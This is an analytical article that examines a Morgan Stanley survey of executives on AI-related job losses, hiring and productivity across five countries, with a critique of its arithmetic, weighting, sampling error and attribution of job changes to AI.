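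The gap is far wider in Japan. 厚生労働省's *令和７（2025）年雇用動向調査結果の概況* (2026), the labour ministry's annual survey of hiring and departures, puts departures for personal reasons in 2025 at 10.2% of employees and departures for the employer's reasons at 0.9%. A company with average turnover could cut its staff by about 5% in a year by replacing only half of those who left for personal reasons.

Morgan Stanley was right to ask about unfilled posts, but they are harder to count than dismissals. Suppose someone resigned in September 2025 and the firm was still looking for a replacement when AlphaWise interviewed its executive in October. The post was perhaps empty only because recruitment is slow. Some vacancies are normal, and the US job openings rate averaged 4.3% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The executive had to leave these vacancies out and report only the posts that were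 empty because of AI.

### A firm with 1,000 jobs

If an executive at a firm that started the year with 1,000 jobs, all filled, gave the survey's average answers, the firm would have eliminated 110 positions, left 120 unfilled and hired 180 people. The formula gives 180 − 230 = −50, a net loss of 5%. The bank reports 4%, probably because of rounding. If someone had left each of the 230 eliminated or unfilled positions, and each hire had added a person, the firm would end the year with 950 employees.

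Small differences in what the executive counted can change that result considerably. Each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the executive's three answers the same.

| Assumption | Formula | Actual change in headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer matches a real departure or an added employee | −50 | −50 |
| 60 of the unfilled roles were planned posts that never had a holder | −50 | +10 |
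| 50 of the hires replaced ordinary leavers whom the executive did not count as losses | −50 | −100 |
| The executive counted 30 vacated posts as both unfilled and eliminated | −50 | −20 |

The planned posts might have been 60 jobs at a new depot that the firm then found it could run with software instead. AI has reduced the firm's demand for labour, but only 170 people left (110 plus 60) and 180 arrived, so the payroll grew by 1% in a year for which the survey records a 5% loss. Strictly, "backfill" applies only to posts that someone has held. But the February summary uses the looser phrase "left unfilled", and an executive who saw similar wording could reasonably have included planned posts.

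Replacement hires are easy to miscount. If a clerk retires and the firm recruits someone who can run its new AI system, the hire is in one sense due to AI, but the retirement is not and doesn't appear among the losses. With 50 such cases, 280 people left and 180 arrived, so the firm has shrunk by 100, twice as much as the formula gives.

Double counting has the opposite effect and overstates job losses. If someone resigns in March, the firm doesn't replace them, and in June it removes the post from its budget, the executive could truthfully report that post as both unfilled and eliminated. If 30 posts were counted twice, a reported loss of 230 positions would actually be 200. A questionnaire that made executives divide their firm's jobs into separate categories would prevent this, but two independent questions would not. Morgan Stanley has not said which it used.

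The net figure is sensitive to all of this because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If executives reported hiring correctly but overstated the losses by five points out of 23, there was no net loss.

### Headcount, jobs and positions

In its February summary, Morgan Stanley describes the same 4% result as a "net reduction in jobs", a "net decline in headcount" and a "net loss of positions". These terms can give different totals, because headcount is the number of people a firm employs, while positions also include vacancies. "Jobs" can mean either.

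| Event, when the executive attributes it to AI | Positions | Headcount | Likely effect on the survey's net figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm removes a job and dismisses its holder | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The firm removes a job and moves its holder to a vacant post | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The holder resigns, and the firm keeps the post but leaves it empty | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The firm removes a post that was already empty when the year began | −1 | 0 | −1 |
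| The firm hires someone into a new post | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The firm hires someone into a post that was empty when the year began | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The formula mixes units, since "eliminated" counts positions and "new hires" counts people. If the firm with 1,000 jobs eliminated 110 positions but moved 40 of the people who held them into vacant posts, its headcount would fall by 10, not 50.

Of the bank's three words, "headcount" is the most likely to mislead, because readers may compare the 4% with payroll records, which need not match it. "Jobs" is vague enough to fit a figure that combines people and positions.

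### The UK's 23% is not a layoff figure

Some reports misreported the British gross loss as layoffs. Codreanu wrote in *Will AI take away jobs?* that 23% of employees in the UK "were laid off in 2025". ITPro called the 23% "jobs lost", which is fair, but also referred to people "already laid off". Bloomberg's original story, which the insurance magazine Carrier Management republished, correctly referred to roles that employers "cut or refrain from backfilling".

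Morgan Stanley has not published the British split between eliminated and unfilled positions, but Fletcher said that a high level of positions not backfilled had contributed to the UK's net loss. The British total of 23% matches the total for all countries (11% eliminated, 12% unfilled). If Britain's unfilled share was above average, its eliminated share must have been below average, at roughly a tenth of jobs. Layoffs would be lower still, since firms can eliminate a position after its holder has left or moved to other work. They probably made up less than half of the 23%, and possibly much less.

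The 15% on the other side of the sum was also misread. It refers to what the bank calls "new hires", who may fill existing jobs. If a company dismisses ten data-entry clerks and hires ten analysts because of AI, it has ten new hires but the same number of jobs as before. Codreanu treated the 15% as new jobs, and the trade site HRreview wrote of "the creation of new roles linked to AI". Workplace Insight's *Artificial intelligence appears to cut more jobs than it creates* stated that British firms had shed more roles than they had created.

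The bank used "cut" for both gross and net job losses, which made them easier to confuse. Fletcher called the eliminated and unfilled positions together "job cuts". The February summary says that firms with 501 to 1,000 employees "cut 15% of positions", but the 15% is their net loss after hiring. If those firms hired at the survey's average rate of 18%, they eliminated or left unfilled about 33% of positions.

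### What the net figure leaves out

Retraining doesn't affect the net figure. At the firm with 1,000 employees, the reported rate of 27% would mean 270 people retrained, more than the 230 positions eliminated or left unfilled. Morgan Stanley has not said what counted as retraining, which could range from an afternoon's introduction to a chatbot to a six-month course for a new occupation. The 27% rate is easier to believe if short courses count.

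In every sector and region, workers with two to ten years' experience had the highest rates of retraining and redeployment. Positions eliminated or left unfilled were most common at the beginner level. Firms may be keeping people who already know the business, giving them different work, and hiring fewer newcomers to learn the old tasks. The bank has not published a separate figure for redeployment, so there is no way to tell how many people whose positions were eliminated moved to another job at the same firm.

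Net job change also leaves out hours worked. A company that cuts everyone's week from 40 hours to 36 uses 10% less labour with no change in jobs. One that replaces a full-time employee with two part-timers may report an extra job for the same amount of work. This matters in a country like Japan, where part-timers make up more than a quarter of regular employees, according to the ministry's figures.

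Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports a theory from Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI is lowering wages without reducing the number of jobs. If Slok is right, workers could lose pay even where net job change is close to zero or positive, as with the 2% gain at American firms.

A firm's net job change also excludes people who work for it without being its employees. Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* (August 2025) reported on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study which found that AI was mainly replacing outsourced and offshore workers. If a retailer replaces a contracted call centre in Manila with a chatbot, it may remove 200 jobs, but its own net job change is zero.

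Outsourcing can also exaggerate the loss. Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage firm in Chelmsford, told Bloomberg that rising employment costs were leading more small businesses to use "AI and outsourcing solutions" for work that local people used to do. When a firm closes five posts and sends part of the work to a contractor, its executive may report five jobs lost to AI, although some of them have moved to the contractor. The figure also leaves out effects on other businesses. If a supermarket uses AI to win customers and hires more staff, the survey counts the new jobs but not those lost at a competing shop.

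### How the gross figures compare with ordinary turnover

Many people join and leave firms even in a normal year, as the official statistics below show. The American rates are approximate because they are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average monthly rates for 2025 multiplied by 12.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: positions eliminated or unfilled because of AI | 17% | 24% |
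| Official: all departures, for any reason | about 40% | 13.7% |
| Official: layoffs and discharges (US); departures for the employer's reasons (Japan) | about 13% | 0.9% |
| Survey: new hires because of AI | 19% | 17% |
| Official: all hires, for any reason | about 40% | 14.7% |

The Japanese answers are very hard to take literally, because executives there credited AI with more hiring than the average Japanese workplace does for all reasons combined. The mix of industries does not explain the gap. In the official categories closest to the five surveyed sectors, hires ranged from 9.6% of employees in manufacturing and in transport to 14.5% in health and welfare. Departures ranged from 9.0% in transport to 14.3% in health and welfare, compared with a reported loss of 24% from AI alone. Official departures also include people whose posts were refilled, so the share of posts left empty must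 have been even lower.

Some of the gap may have ordinary explanations. Counting unfilled planned posts, or eliminated jobs whose holders moved elsewhere in the firm, can raise the reported loss without anyone leaving. Japan's labour ministry (厚生労働省) excludes transfers between sites of the same company from its hiring figures, while an executive might count them as hires. Firms that adopted AI early may also hire and lose staff faster than others, and a few people make up a large percentage of a small firm's staff. These effects would have to be very large to explain why the hiring attributed to AI exceeds a typical employer's total hiring.

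The American answers are barely plausible. For them to be accurate, a firm with average turnover would have had to make almost half of its hires because of AI.

Some executives may have reported all of the year's hires and departures, since those are the totals a personnel department has readily available. That would roughly fit the Japanese hiring figure, but not the Japanese losses or the American hiring figure, which is about half of normal hiring. Other executives may have given the share of jobs that AI had changed in some way, or answered for their own department, where the changes were larger than in the firm as a whole.

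Official turnover in the United States is nearly three times as high as in Japan, yet the survey's hiring figures for the two countries are only two points apart, and its job-loss figure is higher for Japan. The effects of AI need not follow ordinary turnover, but answers taken from personnel records would probably have reflected more of that difference. Most executives probably gave a rough impression of how much AI had changed their workforce, perhaps by choosing from ranges such as 11% to 20%.

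If executives exaggerated hiring and losses by the same factor, they exaggerated the net loss by that factor too. With a threefold exaggeration, the reported −4% would really be about −1.3%. If they reported all staff changes, the net figure is the overall change in their firms' headcount, whether or not AI caused it.

Workers' own reports give another rough check on the American losses. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers online in the summer of 2026, as Dixon describes in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Firms using AI employ about a third of American workers. If those firms had all lost 17% of their positions in a year, and half of those losses were dismissals, nearly 3% of all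 American workers would have lost a job to AI in that year, about the same share as reported losing one since 2023.

The two surveys could both be accurate. People still out of work may be missing from a survey of workers, those who lost a job may not know AI was the reason, and nobody can report losing a post that was never filled. Morgan Stanley's firms were also more experienced with AI than most. But dismissals on that scale across all AI-using firms would be hard to reconcile with workers' answers, which is another reason to think much of the 17% consisted of posts that people had left voluntarily or that had never been filled.

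## How the answers became country and overall averages

To turn 935 answers into one figure, AlphaWise had to decide how much each firm counts within its country and how much each country counts in the total. Morgan Stanley has not publicly described either choice, but readers can infer a good deal about both from the published results.

### The country results

The country figures come from ITPro, and the overall figures in the last row from Morgan Stanley.

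| | Jobs eliminated or unfilled | New hires | Net job change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23% | 15% | −8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| US | 17% | 19% | +2% |
| Simple average of the five | 22.4% | 18.2% | −4.2% |
| Published overall figures | 11% + 12% | 18% | −4% |

Lower hiring accounts for the whole four-point gap between British and German firms. British firms' hiring was five percentage points lower, while the share of jobs they eliminated or left unfilled was one point smaller. Fletcher also gave low hiring as the main reason for the British result.

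Gross losses are almost identical in the UK, Japan, Germany and Australia, so the ranking of those four depends on hiring. Of the ten points between the US and the UK, six come from smaller losses in the US and four from more hiring there. Bloomberg's story, as Carrier Management republished it, described the British cuts as similar to those of peers in other countries, which is true of Japan, Germany and Australia but not of the US.

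The story also called the British net loss twice the international average, which is correct but slightly understates the gap between Britain and the other countries, because the average includes Britain. The British loss is nearly two and a half times the 3.25% average for the other four countries.

### Why 11 plus 12 minus 18 makes 4

Rounding can explain why the simple averages appear to give a net loss of 5% when the published figure is 4%. Suppose eliminated jobs averaged 10.7%, unfilled jobs 11.7% and hires 18.2%. These round to 11%, 12% and 18%, which give a net loss of 5%. The unrounded figures give a loss of 4.2%, which rounds to 4%.

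Rounding raised both parts of the gross loss, so the mismatch need not be a mistake. In the second survey, the same calculation works without adjustment. Adding the 12% and 15% reported in Pound Sterling Live and subtracting hires of 22% gives the published loss of 5%.

### How much each country counted

The simple averages closely match the published figures, so the five countries probably had about equal weight. AlphaWise could have done this by interviewing similar numbers in each country and averaging all 935 answers, or by averaging the five national results.

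The match doesn't prove that the weights were equal. If the other four countries shared the remaining interviews evenly, between about 150 and 240 of the 935 respondents could have been American (an even split among all five would be 187), and the overall figures would still round to the published ones. The figures do rule out weighting by workforce size, because the US would then supply half of the total.

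Official statistics show how much that would change. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts US employment at 164.0 million in December 2025. The Japan Economic Foundation's *Number of Employed Increases for 5th Year* gives an average of 68.3 million for Japan in 2025, and Destatis' *Employment in November 2025 virtually unchanged from October* (2026) gives 46.0 million for Germany. The ONS figure for Britain is 34.3 million for the three months to January 2026. Queensland Treasury's *Labour Force, December 2025* (2026) gives 14.7 million for Australia.

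| | People in work (millions) | Share of the total | Survey's net job change | Contribution to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 164.0 | 50.1% | +2% | +1.00 |
| Japan | 68.3 | 20.9% | −7% | −1.46 |
| Germany | 46.0 | 14.1% | −4% | −0.56 |
| UK | 34.3 | 10.5% | −8% | −0.84 |
| Australia | 14.7 | 4.5% | −4% | −0.18 |
| All five | 327.3 | | | −2.04 |

The net loss falls by half, to about 2%. Hiring barely changes, at 18.3% of jobs, but the gross loss drops to 20.4%, well below the roughly 23% that the bank published.

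Neither average is wrong. The 4% describes the average country in the survey, so Fletcher's phrase "all-country average" is fair. The 2% is closer to what most people would take the February summary's word "globally" to mean, although the survey covers only five rich countries. A better overall average would weight each country by the number of people who work for AI-adopting firms in the five industries, but no official source counts those workers. The US would probably still dominate that average because it is so much larger than the other countries.

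If the second survey also weighted its five countries equally, an overall loss of 5%, a British loss of 6% and a German gain of 1% imply an average loss of nearly 7% across the US, Japan and Australia. At least one of those three must then have done about as badly as the UK, and probably worse. That would explain why the bank described the UK in May as "among the most impacted", when it had been the most impacted in the first survey.

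### Averaging firms or pooling jobs

Within a country, the same choice arises between firms of different sizes. Take two invented companies:

| | Jobs at the start | Change in jobs | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 20 | +4 | +20% |
| Large firm | 980 | −98 | −10% |
| Average of the two percentages | | | +5% |
| Both firms' jobs pooled | 1,000 | −94 | −9.4% |

Averaging the two firms' percentages gives a sizable gain, even though together they have lost almost a tenth of their jobs. That average shows what happened at the average firm. The percentage change in their combined jobs counts every job equally, so it is the one to use for estimating how many people AI has affected.

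In the February summary, firms with fewer than 49 employees gained 4%, and those with 501 to 1,000 lost 15%. ("Fewer than 49" is probably a slip for "fewer than 50", since survey bands usually run from 1 to 49.) Pooling the jobs from all firms would pull the overall figure strongly towards the larger firms' 15% loss.

This gives a clue to what AlphaWise did. Assume that a third of the firms had about 25 employees, a third about 275 and a third about 750. If every firm counted equally, the middle group must have lost about 1% of its jobs for the overall result to be −4%, which would put it between the other two groups. If AlphaWise pooled the jobs, the middle group must have grown by about 25%, which is hard to believe when the small firms grew by 4%. So the 4% loss is probably an average of firms' percentages. This inference would fail if the sample also included a good number of companies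 with many thousands of employees and small losses, because their jobs would dominate the pooled total.

When each firm counts equally, small firms strongly influence the average, and their percentages swing widely. At a firm with 25 employees, one extra person is a 4% gain. A firm can't lose more than 100% of its jobs, but its percentage gain has no upper limit. A start-up that grows from five people to 15 has gained 200%, enough to raise the average for a country with 187 respondents by more than one percentage point. Researchers often limit the influence of such answers by capping them or by reporting the median, the result for the firm in the middle. The bank has not said whether it did either.

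Differences in the mix of firm sizes could also distort the comparison between countries. If the survey covered only the two published size groups, and AI had the same effect on firms of a given size everywhere, a country where 90% of respondents came from small firms would show a gain of about 2%, like the US, and one where 37% did would show a loss of 8%, like the UK. The real samples are unlikely to have differed that much, and quotas for firm size would have kept them similar. But a smaller difference could still account for a few points of the ten-point gap, and checking this would require the number of firms of each size surveyed in each country.

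According to the summary, job cuts were more pronounced in "larger corporations", but these were firms with 501 to 1,000 employees, which are mid-sized at most. Very few S&P 500 companies are that small, and the bank has published no job figures for the size range that includes most of the companies behind its $920 billion estimate. The size results therefore don't show that AI lets big corporations shed staff while small businesses thrive.

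### Which employees were most affected

It is similarly unclear what the results by experience count, which may explain why the worst-affected group was beginners in the February summary but people with two to five years' experience in Bloomberg's British report.

British firms may really differ from the five-country average, but the two statements also use different measures. The summary refers to a number of roles, while Bloomberg refers to what employers were most likely to do, which sounds like a share of firms. If 60 employers each cut one job for someone with three years' experience, and 20 employers each cut ten beginners' jobs, more employers cut the experienced jobs even though more beginners' jobs were lost (200 against 60).

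Neither measure gives the share of jobs at each level that were eliminated. A retailer that employs mostly beginners will eliminate mostly beginners' jobs even if AI affects every level equally. To show that AI affects beginners most, the bank would have to compare those shares, and it may have done so in the version for clients.

Worldwide, firms were most likely to retrain or redeploy people with two to ten years' experience, a group that also overlaps with the British one. The two findings are compatible, since a company might retrain half of its junior analysts and let the other half go.

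### How precise the figures are

Even splits of 187 firms per country, and about 37 per sector within it, would be small enough to give quite different averages by luck alone. The usual measure of that luck is the margin of error, which for an average is roughly:

margin of error = 1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

Here *n* is the number of firms and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their answers vary. If AlphaWise drew many random samples and calculated this range around each average, about 95% of the ranges would include the true figure.

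The bank has not published *s*, the variation between firms, for the job figures, so the margins below are illustrations. They assume random sampling and three possible values of *s*, in percentage points of net job change.

| | Firms | *s* = 10 | *s* = 20 | *s* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole survey | 935 | ±0.6 | ±1.3 | ±1.9 |
| One country, or one sector | 187 | ±1.4 | ±2.9 | ±4.3 |
| One sector in one country | 37 | ±3.2 | ±6.4 | ±9.7 |

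The middle column seems the most reasonable guess, because the averages for small firms and for larger firms are 19 points apart. On that assumption, the overall loss of 4% and the British loss are clearly different from zero. The American gain of 2% is not, so American firms might have had no net change or a slight loss.

Comparisons between countries are even less certain, because chance affects both averages. With *s* at 20, two countries need to differ by about four points before the gap is unlikely to be luck. The gap between the UK and the US is well above that, and the gap between the UK and Germany is about at the threshold. Japan's 7% is indistinguishable from the UK's 8%, so the headlines that put the UK first could as easily have put Japan first.

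The European sector results rest on even smaller samples. Fletcher's figure of a 13% loss at European car companies would come from about 75 British and German firms, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. She compares it with the worldwide figure of 10% for the same sector, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Official statisticians routinely publish these margins of error. The ONS estimated that British employment rose by 388,000 over the year to the winter of 2025–26, plus or minus 298,000. That margin is about 0.9% of everyone in work, and it comes from a household survey covering roughly 78,000 people. The ONS still labels the results "official statistics in development" because of continuing trouble with response rates.

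The larger weakness of any margin of error is that it covers only chance, not response problems like these. If executives with dramatic stories about AI were more willing to take part, the whole range would be wrong, and interviewing ten times as many of them would not correct it. Yotzov and colleagues reduced this risk by surveying almost 6,000 executives from stratified samples, which means they divided firms into groups and sampled each group separately. Morgan Stanley may have set quotas to similar effect, but filling quotas with volunteers does not produce a random sample.

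### The productivity average

Productivity is the one subject on which the bank has published how the answers were spread out as well as their average, 11.5%.

An analyst can calculate that average from the published bands, even if no executive gave an exact figure, by assigning each band a typical value, usually its midpoint, and weighting it by the share of firms in the band. The shares for the first two bands below are guesses at what the bank meant by "nearly half" and "about a third", and 27% is the value the open-ended top band needs to produce that average.

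| Reported gain | Share of firms | Assumed typical gain | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 48% | 5.5% | 2.6 |
| 11% to 20% | 33% | 15.5% | 5.1 |
| More than 20% | 14% | 27% | 3.8 |
| None, or unknown | 5% | 0% | 0.0 |
| All firms | 100% | | 11.5 |

The published average is therefore equally consistent with multiple-choice answers and with exact answers that the bank later sorted into bands for a chart. If executives chose from bands, the ".5" means very little. The true average could then be anywhere from about 7%, if every firm was at the bottom of its band, to about 16%, if every firm was at the top and none was above 30%.

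Bands would matter even more for the job figures, because the formula for net job change has two kinds of loss and only one kind of gain. Suppose a firm eliminated 2% of its jobs, left 2% unfilled and hired 4%, for a net change of zero. Its executive would tick "1% to 10%" for all three. If the analyst scored each answer as 5.5%, the firm would appear to have lost 11% and gained 5.5%, a net loss of 5.5%. This would also help explain why the gross figures look so high compared with ordinary staff turnover. Whether the job questions used bands is unknown. If they did, the effect would push all five countries in the same direction, so it could not by itself explain why American firms gained jobs and British firms lost them.

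The national productivity figures are close together. Bloomberg reported 11.5% for the UK, and Fletcher gave 10.8% for the US and 10% to 11% for Europe. Australia had the largest gain and Germany the smallest. The UK figure is the same as the five-country average, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The bands imply a standard deviation of about eight points between firms. That would put the margin of error for one country at a little over one point, so Bloomberg was right to treat the British and American gains as virtually the same.

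It is less clear what the executives meant by productivity. The summary calls it "net productivity" at one point but doesn't define it. The standard meaning is output per worker or per hour. If the average firm produced 11.5% more per worker with 4% fewer workers, its total output rose by about 7% in a year (1.115 × 0.96 = 1.07). The American figures imply a rise of 13%. Those would be very large gains for supermarkets, hauliers and car makers, especially since they are supposed to come from AI alone. Many executives probably used a looser meaning, such as the time staff save on tasks for which they use AI. A 12% saving on half of a firm's work is only a 6% saving overall, and it raises output only if staff use the spare time productively.

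## How job changes were attributed to AI

The executives judged which job changes AI had caused. Morgan Stanley describes the eliminated and unfilled jobs as changes that respondents said AI adoption had "led to". In its public accounts of the survey, the bank doesn't mention a comparison with firms that don't use AI, a check against payroll records, or headcounts from before and after a firm adopted AI. The published design therefore includes no way to detect when an executive misjudged the cause.

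It is unclear how large a role AI had to play for a job change to be attributed to it. The February summary uses "led to", but Fletcher said on the podcast that AI "contributed to" the eliminated jobs. Suppose a supermarket chain closes 40 office posts, partly because wages rose and partly because software can now process its invoices. AI contributed to all 40 closures, but people could disagree about how many it led to. If the questionnaire used "contributed to", executives would have reported more losses, and probably more hires, than if it used "led to".

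### What an executive had to work out

To answer accurately, an executive had to recall a year of staffing changes, imagine the same year without AI, and express the difference as a percentage. A haulage company, for example, might have had 200 jobs in October 2024 and 188 a year later. Its records would show that it lost 12 jobs, but not how many it would have had without AI, which economists call the counterfactual. If it would have had 196, AI eliminated eight jobs, or 4%. If the company had lost a big customer and would have shrunk to 185 without AI, AI saved three jobs.

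Some losses also have two causes. The haulier might have kept its dispatchers if either their wages hadn't risen or scheduling software hadn't existed, so one executive could truthfully attribute those losses to wages and another to AI. Morgan Stanley has published no figures for job changes due to anything other than AI, so it is unclear whether the questionnaire let executives divide the responsibility.

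### Which way the errors push

| Error | Reported losses | Reported hires | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons | Too high | Unaffected | Too high |
| Playing down AI's part in cuts | Too low | Unaffected | Too low |
| Crediting AI for hires that growth would have brought anyway | Unaffected | Too high | Too low |
| Including changes from before October 2024 | Too high | Too high | Usually too high |
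| Forgetting posts that nobody refilled | Too low | Unaffected | Too low |
| Judging the whole firm by a department that uses AI heavily | Usually too high | Usually too high | Could go either way |

The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) attributes the term "AI washing", which means blaming AI for unrelated job cuts, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may be more comfortable talking about new technology than about its own mistake. The article raises the possibility that Meta, which was closing its virtual world Horizon, was presenting an old failure as an efficiency gain from AI.

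An executive has less to gain from attributing job cuts to AI in a bank's questionnaire than in a statement to shareholders. But an executive who has spent months telling staff that AI explains the cuts may well give the same answer in a survey. Executives also have reasons not to mention AI, such as avoiding bad publicity or trouble with unions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) argues that companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate AI's role.

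Mistakes about hiring are probably just as common. A growing property firm that recruits ten analysts and gives them AI tools might describe all ten as AI hires, even though it would have hired eight of them without AI. Such mistakes make AI look better for employment than it is.

The net loss of 4.2% disappears if about a fifth of the reported losses had causes other than AI. It nearly doubles, to 7.8%, if a fifth of the hires would have happened anyway. If both are true, the errors mostly cancel and the net loss is a little over 3%.

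Faulty recall can also inflate the figures. People often remember past events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping. Most of the firms had been using AI for more than two years, so their executives could mistakenly include earlier changes. If an executive reports 15 months of steady change as 12, every figure is 25% too high, and a true net loss of 3.2% becomes 4%. Forgetting has the opposite effect, especially for unfilled posts, which involve no memorable event such as a dismissal or leaving party.

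An executive who knows only part of the firm could overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on jobs, though enthusiasm for AI probably leads executives to overestimate it. In surveys of workers, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that people who used AI intensively, for core work such as programming, were more afraid of losing their jobs to it, well before any losses occurred. Executives at firms experienced with AI could similarly infer from what the software can do that it has already changed their staffing.

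### The case for asking executives

Executives know the reasons for their staffing decisions, which no public dataset records. For example, a finance director might decide not to replace accounts clerks who resign because software can handle the invoices. Official records would show these departures as ordinary resignations.

This matters especially here because unfilled posts make up slightly more than half of the gross loss. Asking firms also gives quick results in five countries whose official statistics differ, and it can detect changes that firms are still making.

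Executives can answer best about a specific decision, such as closing a data-entry team after buying software to replace it. They know much less about what their firm would have done without AI, particularly when sales, wages and technology all changed in the same year. Asking what they decided and why would probably give more reliable answers than asking for a percentage of all jobs.

### British payroll costs

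Rising labour costs gave British employers another strong reason to cut jobs. In October 2024 the government announced that from April 2025 employers' national insurance, a payroll tax, would rise from 13.8% to 15% and apply to annual pay above £5,000 instead of £9,100. The main adult minimum wage rose the same April, from £11.44 to £12.21 an hour. For an employer paying the full tax, the two changes added about £2,500 a year, or 10%, to the cost of a minimum-wage employee working 37.5 hours a week. A larger tax allowance protected the smallest employers. The increases took effect in the middle of the survey's 12 months. Food shops and nursing homes, which belong to two of the surveyed industries, have many low-paid staff.

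Britain's gross loss was 23%, slightly below the 24% in Germany, Japan and Australia. It would probably have been unusually high if British executives had passed off many cost-driven cuts as AI cuts. The many unfilled posts that Fletcher mentioned do fit the cost explanation, since freezing recruitment is an easy response to a payroll tax. Some relabelling is likely, but it can't be the main reason Britain came last.

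Payroll costs could more easily explain Britain's low hiring. A firm that finds staff expensive will recruit fewer people for every purpose, including new work that AI makes possible. If British firms had matched Germany's AI-related hiring, their net loss would have been 3%. Up to five percentage points of the 8% net loss could therefore reflect conditions in Britain that held back hiring, even if every executive answered honestly.

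Slow growth is a less convincing explanation. Germany's economy shrank in 2023 and 2024 and barely grew in 2025, yet German executives credited AI with hires equal to 20% of jobs.

Vacancy figures give a rough check from outside the survey. According to a Bloomberg story republished by Carrier Management, British vacancies in occupations likely to be affected by AI, such as software development and consulting, had fallen 37% since 2022, compared with 26% elsewhere. If the exposed occupations would otherwise have followed the rest, AI accounts for 11 of the 37 points, and other causes for more than two-thirds of the fall. The 11 points may overstate AI's effect, because technology companies had been hiring unusually fast in 2022 and their vacancies had further to fall. But minimum-wage and tax rises probably reduced vacancies more in the lower-paid occupations in the comparison group, which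 would hide part of AI's effect.

Fletcher said of this British result that separating AI from wider economic forces "remains challenging". In the February summary, Byrd thought it "too early to definitively say" that AI was a main force behind recent changes in the labour market, although he saw some signs of disruption in the data. Both warnings apply to the survey's own percentages, because each executive had to separate the effects of AI from those of wider economic forces at a single firm.

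### Weak car sales

Weak sales are the obvious rival to AI as an explanation for the car industry's 10% net loss, as Fletcher acknowledged for Europe.

These causes are easy to confuse because AI can determine which jobs a company cuts without changing how many. Suppose a parts maker with 500 employees loses orders and has to cut 50 jobs. It has just installed cameras that check parts automatically, so it lays off 25 inspectors and 25 other employees. The executive reports 25 jobs lost to AI, or 5% of the workforce. Without the cameras, the company would have kept the inspectors and cut 25 more jobs elsewhere, so the total would still have been 50.

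The bank could test this by comparing car companies whose sales fell with those whose sales rose. If the growing companies reported similar job losses, AI would be a much more credible cause. If the losses came almost entirely from shrinking companies, executives were probably blaming AI for job losses caused by a downturn. Morgan Stanley has published no such comparison, so the 10% can't yet be read as the effect of AI alone.

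### Do firms' stated reasons match what they do?

Companies that announce layoffs usually give reasons other than AI. The American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, or 4.5% of the total, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's *The AI efficiency illusion* (2025) reports that employers attributed over 128,000 cuts to restructuring. It also mentions expert estimates that automation influenced more than 150,000 cuts, nearly three times the number that employers attributed to AI.

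Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), published in the same month as the first reports of Morgan Stanley's results, likewise notes that more firms were blaming AI for job losses but that they cited traditional reasons "far more commonly". The consultancy then looked at output per worker, which doesn't depend on how firms explain job losses. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, but in general it wasn't.

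That evidence fits poorly with the average productivity gain of 11.5% reported by executives in Morgan Stanley's survey. If experienced AI firms employed only 10% of a country's workers and were otherwise average, a true gain of that size would add over one percentage point to national productivity growth in a year, which would be hard to miss in a rich country. But national figures can't establish what happened at the 935 firms, and those firms may be a smaller or less typical part of the economy than this example assumes.

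Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, studied companies' conduct more directly in *Tracking Artificial Intelligence Sentiment in the US Labor Market* (April 2026), written with Yuye Ding, Jun Wu and Yucheng Yang. The project covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, and tracks their AI staff, hiring, retention and pay premiums, along with the views of employees and executives. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma says the material consists of millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, thousands of company financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years.

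As companies announced AI investments more often, they also announced more job cuts due to AI. Ma thinks managers are deliberately cutting payroll to show a quick return on their AI spending. Some companies started the layoffs before they invested, to free up money for AI.

Those early layoffs show that "because of AI" is ambiguous. A company can't have replaced workers with software it hadn't yet bought, but an executive could still honestly say that AI led to the cuts if the company made them to pay for it. Morgan Stanley's public accounts don't distinguish between jobs that AI now does, jobs that firms cut to pay for AI, and jobs that firms cut in the hope that AI would soon do them, although only the first kind is evidence of what AI can replace.

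The average share-price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero. For more than half of them, it was negative or close to zero, although shares in some companies, such as the payments firm Block, jumped. This contrasts with Fletcher's observation that European companies cutting the most staff had outperformed. However, Ma looked at reactions to announcements, while Fletcher compared groups of companies, which can outperform for many reasons besides job cuts. If managers expect investors to reward them for naming AI, they have a motive to name it even if investors don't.

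Ma's team also found that employees' feelings about AI were strongly associated with a firm's productivity, while managers' feelings had no real correlation with it. Managers were also much more optimistic. Both findings should reduce confidence in executives as judges of AI's effects, particularly on productivity. The association doesn't prove Ma's further claim that employees' pessimism lowers productivity, because people at struggling firms have good reasons to be pessimistic in general.

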